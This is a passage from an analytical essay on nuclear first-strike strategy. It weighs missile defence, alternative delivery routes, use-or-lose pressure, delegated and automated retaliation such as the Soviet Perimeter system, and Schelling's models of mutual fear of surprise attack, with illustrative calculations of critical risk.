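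Interceptors in orbit could attack missiles before they release decoys. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that it would take more than 1,600 to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18, and many times more for a missile that accelerates faster. If the number needed grew in proportion to the number of missiles, the 100,000 interceptors that Pimpale imagines could stop about 60 Hwasong-18s launched together, more than enough for ten survivors. However, the defender would see the interceptors going up over several years and could use that time to build more weapons or sabotage the system.

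A limited defence may also make leaders take more risks. Powell (2003) examined crises between the United States and new nuclear states and found that national missile defence would give the United States somewhat more freedom to act. He also found that, unless the defence was extremely effective, it would probably raise the risk of nuclear weapons hitting the United States.

### Other routes and other victims

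The attacker's defences against long-range missiles do not stop every way of delivering a warhead. The defender could use stealth bombers or torpedoes, or smuggle weapons into the attacker's country, possibly before the war. China keeps most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so some could survive even if every launcher were destroyed. Chinese agents might take months to deliver one, but retaliation does not have to be quick.

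The defender can also hit the attacker's allies. Glaser and Fetter note that when the United States could destroy most of China's intercontinental missiles, China also had mobile missiles within range of Japan, Taiwan and Guam that were much harder to find. If American leaders count the loss of Tokyo as their own loss, those missiles belong in H(S).

The strike itself would also do harm. In the earlier barrage calculation, attacking only China's 28 DF-41 launchers took 196 warheads. Fallout could reach neighbouring countries, and soot from burning cities could damage harvests around the world. Glaser and Fetter cite research suggesting that nuclear war could put a billion people at risk of starvation. If these effects harmed the attacker by an additional 10% of the harm the full arsenal would do, the critical risk with ten survivors would rise from 60% to about 64%. The increase is small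 because a war the attacker did not start would probably have similar effects.

### Pressure to use weapons before losing them

The attack itself can change the chance that the defender fires, which has so far been a fixed number. In the Isegoria extracts, Schelling considers two extreme cases. If the enemy is certain to fire everything at cities as quickly as possible, the argument for attacking its weapons at once is conclusive. If the enemy would prefer to pause and negotiate, but would fire its weapons rather than lose them, an all-out attack on them "would simply pull the trigger".

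This is a particular problem for an attacker that has to hunt launchers in several waves. Suppose the first wave leaves 20 warheads, and there is a 40% chance that the defender will fire them all if the attacker stops. Stopping then carries an expected harm of 34% of what the full arsenal would cause. If the attacker sends a second wave, and the crews see it coming and fire ten warheads before it lands, the harm is at least 60% of that full-arsenal harm. The attacker may therefore be worse off than if it had stopped, even if the second wave destroys every remaining launcher.

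The pressure to use nuclear weapons can begin before any nuclear attack. Glaser and Fetter worry that China, losing a conventional war, might use a few nuclear weapons early to make the United States stop, because it feared losing the chance later. Green and Long saw a contradiction and asked why vulnerability would push China to use a few weapons if the threat of American retaliation would deter it from doing so. Glaser and Fetter answered that China would probably be deterred, but perhaps not in a war over something as important to it as Taiwan.

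They also accept that this pressure is probably weaker than the one people feared in the Cold War. Schelling compared that danger to a gunfight in which whoever shoots first survives. China cannot save itself by shooting first, because it cannot destroy much of the American nuclear force. Its incentive is to use a few weapons for bargaining while it still has them.

### Delegated and automatic retaliation

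An attacker may hope that surviving crews will never receive an order to fire. The defender can prevent this by delegating launch authority before the attack. Glaser and Fetter explain that the attacker must then destroy many more people and communication links, but that delegation also raises the risk that an officer will launch without permission.

Green and Long doubt that authoritarian governments would accept that risk. They write that Soviet leaders abhorred delegation and that Soviet procedures required three members of the high command to authorise a launch and two generals to supply parts of the code.

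But the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it could not reach the leadership, it automatically passed launch authority to a lower-level official operating the system. The Soviet government could therefore keep tight control in peacetime and still retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. A successful strike on such a defender's leadership could make retaliation more likely.

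Automation can also make a threat easier to believe. Schwartz and Horowitz ran a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the public, using a hypothetical scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia and threatened nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. The experiment was about coercion rather than retaliation, but a government with ten surviving warheads would also have to convince an enemy that it would fire them.

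### Holding the survivors back

A defender with ten warheads left may have good reasons not to fire them. Its own cities may still be standing, and the attacker probably has enough weapons left to destroy them. Schelling argues in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the power to hurt is most useful when a government holds it in reserve. Once the defender has fired its last warheads, it has nothing left to threaten or bargain with.

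American policy has sometimes tried to encourage such restraint. In a June 1962 speech, Defense Secretary McNamara said that even in a general war, the main targets should be the enemy's military forces, to give the enemy the strongest possible incentive to spare American cities. Schelling treated the cities left standing as hostages.

If there is only a 25% chance that the defender eventually fires its ten warheads, the critical risk falls from 60% to 15%. The strike could then leave the attacker better off than waiting, even at fairly modest odds of war. It would still have failed as a disarming strike, because the defender could use the remaining warheads to demand a ceasefire, territory or an end to the attacks. H(S) would have to include whatever the attacker lost through any concessions.

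Restraint would be hard to maintain after a large attack on mobile launchers. Schelling warned that a campaign against weapons would be noisy, would probably disrupt the enemy's command, and would make it hard for the enemy to see which targets the attacker was sparing. Hundreds of explosions along roads might look much like an attack on the whole country.

Even a defender that wanted to disarm might be unable to prove that it had done so. Schelling observed that a government gains from making its opponent believe it has hidden weapons, but may later be unable to show that it has none. An attacker that had lost track of several launchers would have reason to keep searching, and their crews would have reason to fear another attack. Schelling suggested that the losing side allow reconnaissance without resistance. For mobile missiles, this could mean ordering the crews to drive to agreed places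 and park in the open.

### How likely war was without a strike

The risk of war in normal times is probably low, but a leader who assumes that war is inevitable can justify almost any strike. Hellman uses a 1% annual chance of nuclear war to show what such a risk would mean over a lifetime. On the scale where the first warheads do most of the harm, even one surviving warhead does 9% of the full arsenal's harm, so a 1% risk would not justify a strike.

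The same annual risk adds up to about 57% over 85 years. This is close to the critical risk for ten survivors, so a leader thinking about the next generation might be tempted to strike now. But a strike would cause harm immediately, while waiting would give governments decades to reduce the risk of war. A country that survived the strike could also rebuild its arsenal, so the strike would not remove the danger for the full 85 years.

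In a crisis, the chance of war depends partly on what each side expects the other to do. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether mutual suspicion could multiply a small risk. In a version from his later book, two players each value peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, simultaneous attacks at 0 and being surprised at −0.5. If each has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, waiting is worth 0.64 and striking 0.4, so neither chooses to attack. If one player's chance rises to 80%, the other does better by striking. The player with the 80% chance can foresee this, so it chooses to strike as well.

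When players calculate in this way, fear makes no difference until it crosses a threshold, and then it causes war. Schelling found that nervous players behave differently, because each one's fear increases the other's. He also showed that a player can sometimes make itself safer by visibly giving up some of its ability to attack by surprise. A government that advertised its success in tracking launchers would do the opposite.

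In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) also compared how badly a country would fare if it struck with how badly it would fare if it waited. They found that cutting the number of American and Soviet weapons would do little for stability by itself, because the types of weapon and how well each side protected them mattered more.

Acquiring a damage-limitation capability can therefore change the chance of war even if nobody uses it. A capability that would reduce the harm of a full war by 40% lowers expected harm only if it raises the chance of war by less than two-thirds, for example from 1% a year to less than 1.67%. Glaser and Fetter expect the added risk to outweigh the benefit, because the capability would worsen relations with China and push both sides to act early in a crisis. Green and Long think it could discourage China from entering a crisis, which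 would lower the risk. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can measure the annual chance of nuclear war precisely enough to detect a change from 1% to 1.67%.
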